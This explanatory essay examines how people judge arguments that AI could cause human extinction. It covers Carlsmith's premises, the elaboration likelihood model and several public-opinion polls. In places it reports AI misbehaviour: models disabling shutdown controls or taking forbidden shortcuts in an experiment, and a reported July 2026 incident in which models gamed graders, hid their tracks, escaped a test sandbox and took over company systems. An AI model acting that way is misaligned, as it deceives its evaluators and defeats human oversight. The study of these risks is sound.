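# How people judge arguments that AI could cause human extinction: trusting the source or weighing the argument

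## The argument for AI existential risk and two ways to judge it

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or permanently and severely disempowers humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro published much of the reasoning behind this worry between 2008 and 2014, well before today's chatbots. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of AI, have since publicly expressed the same worry, and in 2023 the British prime minister convened an international summit on the risk. Philosophers and computer scientists still dispute whether the reasoning is sound.

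Some people judge the claim that AI could cause human extinction by asking who is making it, what that person knows, what they stand to gain and who else agrees. They rely on credibility cues, which are features of the source or setting that people use to judge a claim without testing its premises. Other people engage with the argument by asking what would have to be true for the claim to hold and checking whether it is. Most people probably do some of both, but which one a belief mainly rests on affects what would change it. News that a researcher gains financially from alarm about AI would weaken a belief based on trust in that researcher, but not one based on experiments with AI systems.

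### Five premises and the doubts about them

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out a leading version of the argument in six premises about the years up to 2070. In a shorter form it has five steps:

1. People build AI systems that outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, strategy and persuasion.
2. These systems pursue goals, in the sense that they make plans and carry them out.
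3. Some of their goals differ from what their developers and users intended.
4. Power helps with almost any goal, so these systems seek it.
5. People fail to stop them and lose control for good.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, and arrived at about 5% for the whole argument. In May 2022 he raised that to more than 10%. The result is very sensitive to the probability given to each step. Someone who gives each of the five steps above an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, ends up at 33%, while someone who gives each a 50% chance ends up at 3%. A low figure for this argument doesn't settle the whole question, because there are other routes to catastrophe. AI Impacts, a research group, lists ten lines of argument, including one in which AI speeds up the invention of other dangerous technologies. Researchers have also presented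 eleven such arguments to 570 Americans.

Recent progress has weakened the case for doubting, as some writers have, that anyone can build systems as capable as the argument requires. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) covers a lecture in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI had brought more advances in mathematics in October 2026 than the previous decade had seen. AI Impacts lists a better objection, which is that power takes many forms and superior competence may not beat all the others in time.

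Capable systems may fail by making inconsistent mistakes rather than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this by giving models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and splitting the error into two parts, error = bias² + variance. Bias is high when a model goes wrong in the same way every time, and variance is high when its wrong answers scatter. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisier. The models dated from 2025, and the main tests had known right answers. Hägele and colleagues also warn that if developers specify the training goal badly, bias could come to dominate as models improve.

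Misalignment, the subject of the third step, is an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. In Carlsmith's example, an AI that misjudges a share price while trying to make money on the stock market is incompetent rather than misaligned, because its objective was fine. Developers can produce misalignment by rewarding the wrong thing. One system, rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomatoes low, learned to put a bucket over its head. A goal can also carry over badly to new settings. One agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests.

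The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that some misalignment is likely but argues that most of it would be harmless. For example, an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. The argument for existential risk requires systems that give far too little weight to human disempowerment. Thorstad sees no example close to this, partly because language models interpret instructions the way people mean them. He asked GPT-4o whether, if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly, it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. It answered no and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a chat answer shows that a model can give the right reply but not what it would do with tools and a score to maximise.

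Thorstad's main target is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Carlsmith, following Bostrom and Omohundro, names self-preservation, protection of one's current goals, better cognitive abilities, better technology and more resources. Thorstad separates three claims that writers tend to run together:

- power would help agents with many different goals;
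- many agents would therefore pursue power;
- many agents would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose control permanently.

Only the last supports the argument, and it does not follow from the others. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he cares about other things too. He raises a similar objection to a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who proved, roughly, that most ways of shuffling an agent's rewards among the possible outcomes favour actions that keep options open, and so disfavour shutdown. But counting shuffles does not show which values training would produce.

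*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) rated the conceptual case for power-seeking as relatively strong and the empirical evidence as weak. More evidence is now available. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-like computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that was usually forbidden. In one task, the model had to save a training run before a cost-control system ended it. It could export the work and ask for an extension, or disable the shutdown controls. Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those cases. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. So models do sometimes break rules because doing so is useful, which lends some support to Thorstad's middle claim.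 But some of the shortcuts were not strictly power-seeking, and low-stakes office tasks cannot show whether any model would go as far as his last claim requires.

The final step is open to doubt because people may be able to switch the systems off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) grants that staying switched on would serve many goals. But it argues that something useful for one goal may not serve all of an agent's goals taken together, so the case for catastrophic resistance to shutdown needs further assumptions.

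### One warning, two readers

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 and said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens in the world, and that resisting them would be as futile as one person trying to hold back the US army.

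One of his examples was an incident from July, when OpenAI had set some new models a hacking task inside a sealed test environment. According to 24 Chasa's report on the lecture, *Експерт от OpenAI*, the models found that they could score better by getting around the rules, and they covered their tracks so that graders would not mark them down. They broke out onto the internet and targeted the code-hosting platform Hugging Face for information about the grading. Less than a week later, they had in effect taken over parts of OpenAI's internal systems and secured high marks.

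A reader who goes by credibility cues can easily establish Christiano's expertise, since he helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots and led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the podcast host Rob Wiblin calls him one of the most "calibrated and thoughtful people" he has met. Three lectures over three nights suggest effort, and Hinton's presence on stage to introduce him suggests some consensus.

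Motive is harder to judge. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he could seem to be speaking against his own side. Infobae also relays the website Gizmodo's point that some safety organisations raise money and benefit from urgency, although Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider only that. Christiano calls the risk high but says that any figure is a subjective opinion, and in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%. A reader could take this as candour or as hedging. A story that sounds like a film plot is also easy to dismiss, and Christiano himself said that the July incident would have sounded like science fiction a year earlier.

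A reader who tests premises would hardly need to know Christiano's name. On capability, this reader would look at the benchmark he cited, in which AI systems now acceptably complete around 40% of freelance tasks that take about ten hours, up from fewer than 2% a year ago. The July incident bears on several steps of the argument. The models worked towards a single goal for days, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI failures are mostly incoherent, although one incident cannot show how common such behaviour is. They pursued a high score by means that nobody at OpenAI wanted, and they took control of computers to get it.

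The incident does not answer Thorstad's hardest objection, however. Christiano and Wiblin say the models involved did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. This reader might therefore accept that AI systems pursue unintended goals but remain unsure that they would seek power over everyone. Christiano also argues that switching such systems off is harder than it sounds, and the reader would still have to check his reasons.

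Either reader could end up alarmed or unmoved, so their verdicts alone would not show how they reached them. This is the basic difficulty in studying such judgments.

### The elaboration likelihood model

Psychologists have studied this problem for decades, mostly with topics far from AI. The best-known framework is the elaboration likelihood model, which Petty and Cacioppo (1986) set out in seven postulates in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. They use "elaboration" to mean how carefully a person thinks about the information relevant to an issue, ranging from no thought to a full examination of every argument.

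The postulates start by assuming that people want to hold correct attitudes. How much they think about an issue depends on their motivation (whether it affects them) and ability (whether they know enough and can concentrate). When both are high, people tend to take what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route, and change their minds or not based on the merits of the arguments. When either is low, people rely on cues such as an expert or likeable source, which is the peripheral route. The less people scrutinise arguments, the more cues matter, and vice versa. Attitudes formed by the central route should last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour better.

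People can care intensely about a topic and still lack the knowledge to assess it, and Petty and Cacioppo expect such people to rely on cues. Human extinction is about as relevant as a topic can be, but few people can judge whether a training method will produce misaligned goals. If the model is right, many worried people will judge the argument by its source because they lack the knowledge to assess it.

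The peripheral route can also involve effort. Working out that a speaker is arguing against their own interest, and must therefore be honest, takes some thought, but Petty and Cacioppo class it as peripheral because the thought is about the speaker. A cue can also serve as an argument. AI Impacts lists "expert opinion" as a separate line of reasoning, which holds that others should take the catastrophe seriously because the people best placed to judge often give it a substantial probability. The listed reply is that most of these groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting. Anyone who weighs that reply is examining expertise as evidence rather than simply trusting a title.

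### The 1981 experiment

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, ran the classic test. They told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that the university was reviewing its policies, and played each of them a recording in favour of a compulsory final exam for seniors in their main subject. The same man read every version. Three things varied:

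- Half the students learned that the change might come the following year, and half that it would take effect in ten years, after they had left.
- Half heard that the report came from a commission under a Princeton professor, and half that a class at a local high school had written it.
- Half heard eight strong arguments with statistics and other data (scores had stopped falling at universities with such exams), and half heard eight weak ones that relied on opinion and anecdote (a friend of the author had taken the exam and now had a prestigious post).

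The students then rated the proposal. These are the average attitudes in standard scores, where higher means more favourable:

| Exam would start | Arguments | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Among students who might have to sit the exam, those who heard strong arguments were about 1.1 points more favourable than those who heard weak ones, averaged across the sources. Those told that the arguments came from an expert were only about 0.1 points more favourable than those told they came from a high-school class. When the exam was ten years away, the gap between sources grew to 0.7 and the gap between arguments shrank to 0.3. Eighteen students who heard no recording averaged −0.18, and only the two groups that heard strong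 arguments about an exam next year were significantly more favourable than that.

Chaiken (1980) had found that the number of arguments swayed involved people, while a likeable speaker swayed uninvolved people. But people can notice how many arguments there are without understanding them, so the number can itself serve as a cue. Petty and colleagues improved on this design by keeping the number at eight and varying the quality of the arguments.

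Still, the result is less clear-cut than textbook summaries suggest. The interaction between relevance and expertise only just reached significance (p < .05). The strength of the arguments also affected how qualified the speaker seemed, and it did so more than the information about his expertise. On an 11-point scale, his qualifications were rated 7.6 with strong arguments and 4.9 with weak ones, compared with 6.8 when he was described as an expert and 5.7 when he was not. People evidently infer competence from what someone says, so if a later study finds a link between trust in a speaker and agreement, we can't assume that the trust came first.

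"Strong" was also loosely defined. Petty and colleagues used it for arguments that had drawn mainly favourable thoughts from students in a pretest, whether or not the arguments were logically sound. Kim (2025) criticises this looseness in *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust* and tests a more concrete difference. Her experiment, with 1,435 people, compared articles about the effects of climate change in Miami that explained how scientists had reached their findings with articles that relied on expert authority. Showing the evidence made people more likely to accept the message but no more likely to support the policy.

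Personal relevance is also hard to define. Johnson and Eagly argued that research traditions had defined "involvement" in different ways. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a doctoral dissertation, calls the evidence that relevance produces unbiased thinking "somewhat unstable" and proposes that it does so only when people know little about the topic beforehand. The 1981 result may therefore not apply directly to AI, since many people already have opinions about it. The experiment increased relevance by moving a date from ten years away to one, and warnings about AI have moved in the same direction, from Carlsmith's 2070 to Christiano's three years. On this model, the nearer date should make people consider the arguments more carefully, provided they can follow them, and this prediction seems worth testing.

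Petty and Cacioppo say that someone who seeks the truth impartially may still not reach it. They compare a person using the central route to a student who has studied for an exam and reasons through each question. This student is more likely to be right than one who guesses from the pattern of earlier answers, but can still be wrong. Thinking can also be biased. People with a stake in one answer may work hard and produce only thoughts that favour it, so a long, well-informed case for or against AI risk may be a defence of what the writer already believed. Cues save scarce time and can lead to the right answer. Whether it is rational to defer to a source depends on how reliable that source is, which the model does not address.

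### What studies can measure

Researchers cannot directly observe which route a person takes, so they have to infer it. The most direct evidence is the probability shift, the difference between a person's stated probability of catastrophe before and after seeing an argument. (This probability is often called P(doom), and its exact wording varies between studies.) A shift shows that something in the presentation had an effect. To learn whether it was the source or the argument, a study has to vary the two separately, as Petty and colleagues did. A second measurement weeks later would help, because changes by the central route should last longer.

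How large an argument's effect appears also depends on the unit used to measure it. A commenter on AI Impacts' list wanted odds instead of percentage points. An argument that doubles the odds moves someone at 50% to 67%, but someone at 1% only to about 2%, so in percentage points the same argument can seem to have a large effect on one person and almost none on another.

A compellingness rating is a person's score for how convincing an argument seemed. People can give a high rating when their probability estimate has no room to move, or when they admire the argument but don't believe its conclusion. The rating alone is little help in telling whether someone trusted the source or weighed the argument, since the students in the 1981 study tended to rate the speaker and the message alike. A high rating with no shift in probability is more informative, because it suggests that something outside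 the argument, perhaps distrust of the whole subject, is keeping the person's belief from changing.

Written reasons are more direct evidence of how people reasoned. Someone who writes "He only wants funding" is judging a motive, while someone who writes "we could switch it off" is disputing a premise. But people may write down whatever is easiest to put into words, or find a reason after making up their minds. Being able to repeat an argument proves little. In the 1981 experiment, the number of arguments that students remembered had almost no relation to how far they agreed (correlations of .05 for the strong message and −.09 for the weak one).

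Tests of whether people know concepts such as instrumental convergence help show whether they are able to weigh the argument. A person who has never met the idea in any form can hardly have evaluated the premise that depends on it. Knowing the term is weaker evidence that someone has evaluated the premise, since they may still take an expert's word on whether the thesis is true. Someone who doesn't know the term may also have worked out the idea independently.

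Cruxes are questions whose answers would substantially change a person's view of the main claim. A sceptic's view seems to depend on a premise of the argument if she says she would change her mind if AI systems resisted shutdown in realistic tests, and on expert consensus if she says a majority of AI researchers would first have to sign a statement. But she is predicting her own reaction, so the real test is whether she changes her view or sets a new condition once the answer is known.

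## Eleven arguments shown to 570 Americans

In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young of AI Impacts measured how much arguments for existential risk from AI shifted people's probability estimates, and asked the same people how compelling they found the arguments. Grace and Young had just written the group's list of these arguments and wanted to know whether the ones they found weakest would also fail to convince the public. Grace wrote up the results that September in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, and called the project a "small and scrappy poll".

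About 570 Americans took part, 500 of them in the main poll and the rest in three smaller ones. AI Impacts found them through Positly, an online service that recruits people for studies. Each person went through the same steps:

1. They estimated how likely very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, is to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity.
2. They read one of eleven arguments.
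3. They said whether they understood it and what they thought of it.
4. They rated how compelling it was, from 1 to 5.
5. They estimated the probability again and could add comments.

Ten of the arguments came from AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, where each consists of a few short premises. The eleventh was a control argument about music.

Because respondents were asked to suppose that advanced AI is built, doubts about whether anyone can build it should not affect their answers. But Grace and Young left "substantially disempowered" undefined, and someone who pictures governments relying heavily on software will answer differently from someone who pictures enslavement. Grace and Young also took respondents' word that they had understood the argument.

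### Small shifts and the answer format

In the main poll, 65% of people gave the same probability before and after reading, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. Among those who read one of the ten real arguments, the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The evidence that reading raised people's estimates at all is fairly weak. In a poll of 500, those percentages mean about 100 people raised their answer and 75 lowered it. If everyone who changed their answer had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap at least that wide would appear about 7% of the time.

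Some people answered by moving a slider, some by clicking a button for a range and some by typing a number. Slider users changed their answers much more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Some of their changed answers were therefore probably not changes of mind.

Respondents who used buttons gave lower probabilities from the start. Two of the buttons stood for "less than 1%" and "1–5%", and according to AI Impacts, Young suggested that these made low answers seem more acceptable. If so, the buttons were a faint credibility cue, since people can infer from a list of options what others consider reasonable.

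Across all formats, the average probability was 24% and the median was 11%, but that median may also result from the buttons. To calculate averages, Grace and Young treated each button as roughly the geometric mean of its range, so the 5–25% button counted as √(5 × 25), or about 11.2%. The median respondent may therefore have clicked that button with anything from 5% to 25% in mind. The method also exaggerates some shifts, because a person whose estimate rises from 4% to 6% moves up one button and is counted as going from 2.2% to 11.2%.

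### Counterarguments reversed the direction

In the first poll, people were much more likely to lower their probability than to raise it, often while saying they found the argument fairly compelling. Grace and Young suspected that the counterarguments they had printed under each argument were the reason. When they removed these in the second and fourth polls, probabilities rose overall. Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their probability, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged.

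Forty people is a small group, but a split that uneven among the 28 who changed their answers would happen by chance only about once in 80 tries. The comparison with the main poll is less reliable because Grace and Young compared separate polls instead of randomly assigning people to see counterarguments or not. With counterarguments, 70% of people changed their answers, compared with 35% in the main poll. A different mix of answer formats could explain part of that difference, but not why most of the movement was downwards.

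It may have been reasonable for counterarguments to reverse the result so dramatically, though one commenter on the AI Impacts post found this "embarrassing (as a human)". Someone who already puts the risk at 24% has probably heard that AI could outsmart people and take over. They are less likely to have heard the listed reply that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. For such a person, most of the new information is sceptical, so their estimate could fall because they engaged with the argument.

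People may instead have taken the presence of objections as a sign that the claim was weak, whatever the objections said. The commenter proposed following each counterargument with a response to try to cancel that effect. Showing people an irrelevant objection would test for the effect more directly. If they still lowered their estimates, they would be reacting to the existence of disagreement rather than its content.

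### An argument about music

Grace and Young presented the control argument, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its text argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third of the eleven arguments for compellingness and ninth for raising probabilities. Grace called this "a bit of a blow" to the idea that the public can recognise a real argument as more compelling than random noise.

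The control ranked third, but it could easily have ranked seventh or eighth in another sample, which makes its high rating less damning. All eleven arguments averaged between 2 and 3 on the five-point scale. AI Impacts released the responses as a public spreadsheet but did not report in its write-up how many people read each argument. If the 500 people in the main poll were divided evenly, each argument had about 45 readers. Assuming a standard deviation of 1.2 points between raters, each average would have a margin of error of about 0.35 points either way.

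A careful reader might also have rated the music argument highly because it is quite a good argument that AI will change music, and participants weren't asked what it was compelling evidence *for*. Such a reader would then leave their probability of catastrophe unchanged, which fits the control's low result on that measure. So when someone rates an argument highly but doesn't change their estimate, distrust is not necessarily the reason. They may have noticed that the argument was irrelevant to the risk of catastrophe.

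Other responses are harder to defend. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their probability from 26% to 0%, explaining that some people expect AI to turn out badly but most expect it to go well. Grace had the impression that such puzzling combinations were more common in the first poll than in the fourth, and thought the counterarguments might be partly responsible.

Some people will change their answer when asked the same question twice, so the effect of an argument's content is the shift after reading it minus the shift in the control group, which read about music. With around 45 people in that group, the poll was too small to establish whether an average rise of 1.3 points was larger than the control group's shift.

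### Why expert opinion came last

The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising probabilities. This surprised Grace, because people constantly cite experts in public to justify concern about the risk. The result could suggest that the public ignores or distrusts experts.

Participants may instead have been responding to the number in the argument, which gives 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to catastrophe. That matches the median in AI Impacts' own 2023 survey of AI researchers. None of the other nine real arguments includes a probability, and 5% was lower than most participants' own estimates. A commenter on the poll guessed that people had overstated their fears at first and then moved towards the experts' number.

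Suppose that someone gives the experts one-quarter of the weight and their own estimate three-quarters:

new estimate = 0.75 × old estimate + 0.25 × 5%

Someone who starts at 11% falls to 9.5%, while someone who starts at 1% rises to 2%. Both defer to the experts equally, but the argument seems to fail with the first person and succeed with the second. If everyone deferred this much, the group's average would fall from 24% to about 19%. Even giving the experts' estimate a weight of 7% would lower the average by 1.3 points, as much as the typical argument raised it. The appeal to experts could therefore rank last among the arguments even if it persuaded nearly everyone who read it to trust the experts.

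*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, AI Impacts' August 2024 snapshot of the list, gives the experts' figure as "0.4% to 5%". The commenter quoted the 5% version, so participants probably saw that one, but the range would have lowered people's estimates further. Another reader complained in a comment to AI Impacts that the list did not separate the claim that catastrophe is possible from the claim that it is likely. A 5% risk supports only the first claim, and it might alarm someone who had never taken the idea seriously but reassure someone who already had.

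None of this shows that people deferred to the experts. If they had ignored the experts completely, the argument should have done about as well as the one about music. It finished only two places lower, so the final ranking is consistent with either deferring to the experts or ignoring them.

The individual responses could separate them. If people move towards the experts, answers that start above 5% should fall and those that start below it should rise. But when people answer the same question twice, their answers also tend to drift towards the group's average, even if they read nothing in between, because an unusually high or low first answer is often partly accidental. The most useful answers are therefore those that start a little above 5% but below the group's average, say at 10%. Deference should lower these answers, while drift towards the average should, if anything, raise them.

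The main poll has too few people to compare changes by starting point. About 45 people read the expert argument, and if 35% of them changed their answer, as in the poll as a whole, that is only about 16 people. The answer buttons would also hide many of the relevant shifts because each covers a range, with 11% and 9.5% under the same button, as are 1% and 2%.

### Which rankings hold up

Sorted by how much they raised probabilities, the eleven arguments fell into three rough groups:

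| Place | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Top three | People with much more power may choose futures that others find catastrophic; AI speeds up the invention of other dangerous technologies; events move too fast for people to control |
| Next three | AI dominates humans as humans dominate other species; competent AI agents pursue goals that are bad for people; people hand most decisions to AI systems that make them better |
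| Bottom five | Developers do not understand how their systems work; AI intensifies harmful competition; very large changes bring large risks; AI contributes to music; experts take the risk seriously (last) |

Carlsmith's argument is closest to the one about competent agents in the middle group. AI Impacts noted that the top three arguments concern ordinary human processes getting out of hand, and the next three concern bad new agents. The numbers hardly support the conclusion that people find the first kind of danger more believable.

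Suppose all eleven arguments were equally good, and each raised the answers of 20% of readers. In a group of 45, that would be nine people on average, but chance alone would often produce anything from four to fourteen. Across eleven such groups, the best and worst would typically differ by eight or nine people, or about 19 percentage points, even though the arguments were equally good.

The average shift is no more precise. If the 35% of people who changed their answer typically moved by 15 points (again an assumption), the average for one argument would have a margin of error of 2.6 points. That is twice the average effect of 1.3 points, so every position in the ranking is uncertain, including last place for expert opinion.

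A later study, Travis M.'s *Study Report*, recruited through the same service and had a similar limit. It asked 403 Americans in October 2025 how worried they were about 16 possible problems with AI, from misinformation to superintelligence. Everyone rated every problem, so each average was based on about nine times as many people as in the AI Impacts poll. Even so, the top three worries were clearly separated only from the bottom twelve, and many neighbouring items had overlapping margins of error.

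Another weakness of the division between bad human processes and bad new agents is that Grace described it after seeing the results. The argument about speed could just as well be grouped with the one about handing decisions to AI, since both are labelled "loss of control" in the list, and moving it would spoil the pattern.

Grace and Young's prediction is better evidence. They started the project to see whether the arguments they found weakest would also fail with the public, and three of those (on poorly understood systems, competition and large impacts) were among the bottom four of the ten real arguments. If they had chosen those three in advance, the probability of this happening by chance would be 4 in 120, or about 3%. So the broad split between the top six and the bottom four may be real. The result would also be a small sign that people respond to an argument's content, since the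 arguments two specialists considered poor were among those that moved people least.

### Separating the source from the argument

Grace and Young varied the arguments but not the person making them. An older experiment with more participants removed the authors' names. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, describes a survey of more than 3,600 of his readers, who were each assigned one of five essays by the last digit of their birth date. Four essays were about the dangers of AI, and the fifth was a placebo about whether the universe is a simulation. Only about 10% of readers were fairly sure who had written the essay they read.

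Concern about AI rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two thirds of that increase remained a month later. People who read any of the AI essays were significantly more concerned than those who read the placebo, but the four essays did not differ significantly. A text can apparently change minds a little without a famous name attached. But everyone knew that Alexander was running the experiment on his own blog, and one commenter wondered whether it would work for someone "less beloved". Readers may have raised their answers partly to be polite to him.

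Alexander also asked about individual steps in the argument, such as whether a superintelligent AI would turn hostile and whether it would then defeat humanity. Some essays focused on different steps, so readers who weighed the argument should have changed their answers most on the steps their essay defended. He found little sign of this, though the data were noisy, and suggested that people who became more worried in general may have raised their answers at every step. Travis M. found a similar pattern in the 2025 study, where a single general level of concern accounted for about half the variation in people's answers about the 16 problems.

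One of the four essays, *Russell, Bostrom, and the Risk of AI*, lost an unusual amount of its effect within the month. A reader complained that it felt too much like an argument from authority, and the elaboration likelihood model predicts that attitudes based on cues such as a source's authority will fade faster than those based on weighing the argument. But Slate Star Codex attributed the drop to noise, and the essay was much shorter than the others, so the drop is at most weak evidence that readers had relied on authority.

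A better test would adapt the design that Petty and colleagues used for the compulsory exam. People would read either a strong or a weak case for the same premise and be told that it came from either an AI researcher or a high-school class. The texts should not mention a probability, because including one made the expert argument so hard to interpret.

Additional groups could see a researcher's probability without an argument, 5% for some people and 50% for others. People who defer to experts should shift their estimates towards the number they saw, and people who ignore experts should shift theirs no more than a group that read about music. Typed answers would avoid the problems with sliders and buttons, and a second survey weeks later would show which changes lasted.

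Such a study would have to be large. If we again assume that 35% of people change their answer, typically by 15 points, the study would need about 310 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between two groups. Testing whether the source changes the effect of a strong argument by two points would take about 620 people in each of the four main groups, or roughly five times as many as in the main AI Impacts poll.

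## The reasons people write in surveys and online comments

The AI Impacts poll measured how far people's estimates moved, but it didn't show why an estimate would move from 10% to 12%. Other researchers have asked people to explain their view in a sentence or two, or have read the comments people leave under articles and videos. The most informative answers are about a one-sentence warning that hundreds of AI experts and public figures signed in May 2023.

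### A warning without premises

The sentence comes from the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories call for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals had signed the statement when it came out.

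The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement doesn't explain how AI could cause extinction, so a reader who wants to test the argument has to find its premises elsewhere. Readers who go by credibility have many cues. The Center gives each signatory's title and says it wants to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists three winners of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computing), the two most cited computer scientists and the writers of the standard AI textbook. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, which some readers take as an admission and others as marketing.

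The number of names on a statement is a less reliable cue than it looks. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the one-sentence statement, but within days he wrote that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he says he had read the sentence as putting AI in the same group as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". *Why They're Worried* (2023) draws on interviews with people who signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Few of them said they had signed because they agreed with all or even most of it. A single sentence leaves less to disagree with than a whole letter, but Schneier's case shows that people can still sign one without fully agreeing with it.

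The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is another kind of cue. Most people know little about training methods but do know that nuclear war is terrible, so they can use the comparison to judge how worried to be. The comparison is also ambiguous. The research organisation Rethink Priorities distinguishes three readings in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*: AI matters exactly as much as the other two risks, it belongs in roughly the same class, or it deserves some place among the risks that governments work on. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could accept the last reading but reject the first. The Center for AI Safety chose a headline that put the risk on the same scale as nuclear war, which is close to the first reading.

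### What 342 people who disagreed wrote

In early June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults about the statement. After adjusting the sample to match the population, it estimated that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. It then asked 1,101 new people whether they agreed and had them briefly explain why. Lance Bush sorted the answers of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and David Moss reviewed them and coded them a second time. An answer could count under several themes. The coders went by what people had written, so "AI is nothing to worry about" did not count as a denial that AI would cause extinction.

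The percentages below are shares of those 342 people, not of everyone surveyed. The numbers of people are approximate, and the last column is an interpretation rather than part of the original coding.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share | People | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 123 | Ranks priorities |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 80 | Denies the conclusion |
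| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 74 | Addresses a premise |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% | 30 | Addresses a premise |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | 30 | Mostly ranks priorities |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% | 17 | Addresses a premise |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 10 | Relies on a cue |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | 2 | Addresses a premise |

These percentages are easy to attribute to the wrong group. Rethink Priorities' press release *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* gives 23% as the share "of respondents" who rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, but about 7% of all 1,101 respondents disagreed and gave that reason. The release also gives 7.9% for "not yet", which in the full report is the share of disagreeing respondents who mentioned both "not yet" and "other priorities".

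The most common reason, that other problems should take priority, is weak evidence about whether people accept the argument for existential risk. Someone can think AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still want the government to deal with climate change first. Many respondents reacted to the comparison itself, and one wrote that AI is "not nuclear war bad". Rethink Priorities points out that such people might still support action on AI. Among those who disagreed, people younger than the median age mentioned other priorities much more often than older people did (43.3% against 27.8%). This finding was exploratory, but it fits the frequent mentions of climate change.

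*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) makes a stronger claim about what such reactions mean for campaigners, arguing that talking directly about extinction is unlikely to build a public movement. The survey answers don't settle that, because everyone in the survey saw a statement that included both the word "extinction" and the comparison.

Between 22% and 36% of those who disagreed addressed a premise. The figure is 36% if nobody gave more than one of the four reasons that address a premise, and 22% if everybody who gave any of them also wrote "not yet". But people can address a premise without testing it. Many who said that AI was not yet a threat treated this as enough to show that nobody needs to worry now. That conclusion needs at least two more premises, that AI will not become dangerous soon and that people could prepare quickly once it did. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that respondents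 may have believed these without writing them down.

Some of their evidence is also out of date. One respondent doubted that dangerous AI was close because Siri couldn't take dictation reliably. Someone who relied on such limits in 2023 would have to reconsider after the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. A respondent who had written a paper in 1984 about AI destroying humanity made the better point that earlier warnings had not come true. That is evidence about how reliable such warnings are, but weak evidence about systems that did not exist in 1984.

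When people explained their answers about control, they mostly assumed that a machine does what people program it to do. One person thought companies must have full control because they could already filter out illegal and sexual content. Another admitted to not understanding AI well and asked why nobody could just shut the computer off, which is the objection to the final step of Carlsmith's argument.

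These answers may also reflect how people picture AI in general. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, studied millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals. One of the three main debates they found was whether AI is a passive tool or closer to a humanlike mind. Someone who pictures a tool has little reason to ask whether it would resist being switched off. The same picture could explain why some respondents thought AI would need consciousness or emotions to be dangerous, which Carlsmith's argument does not assume.

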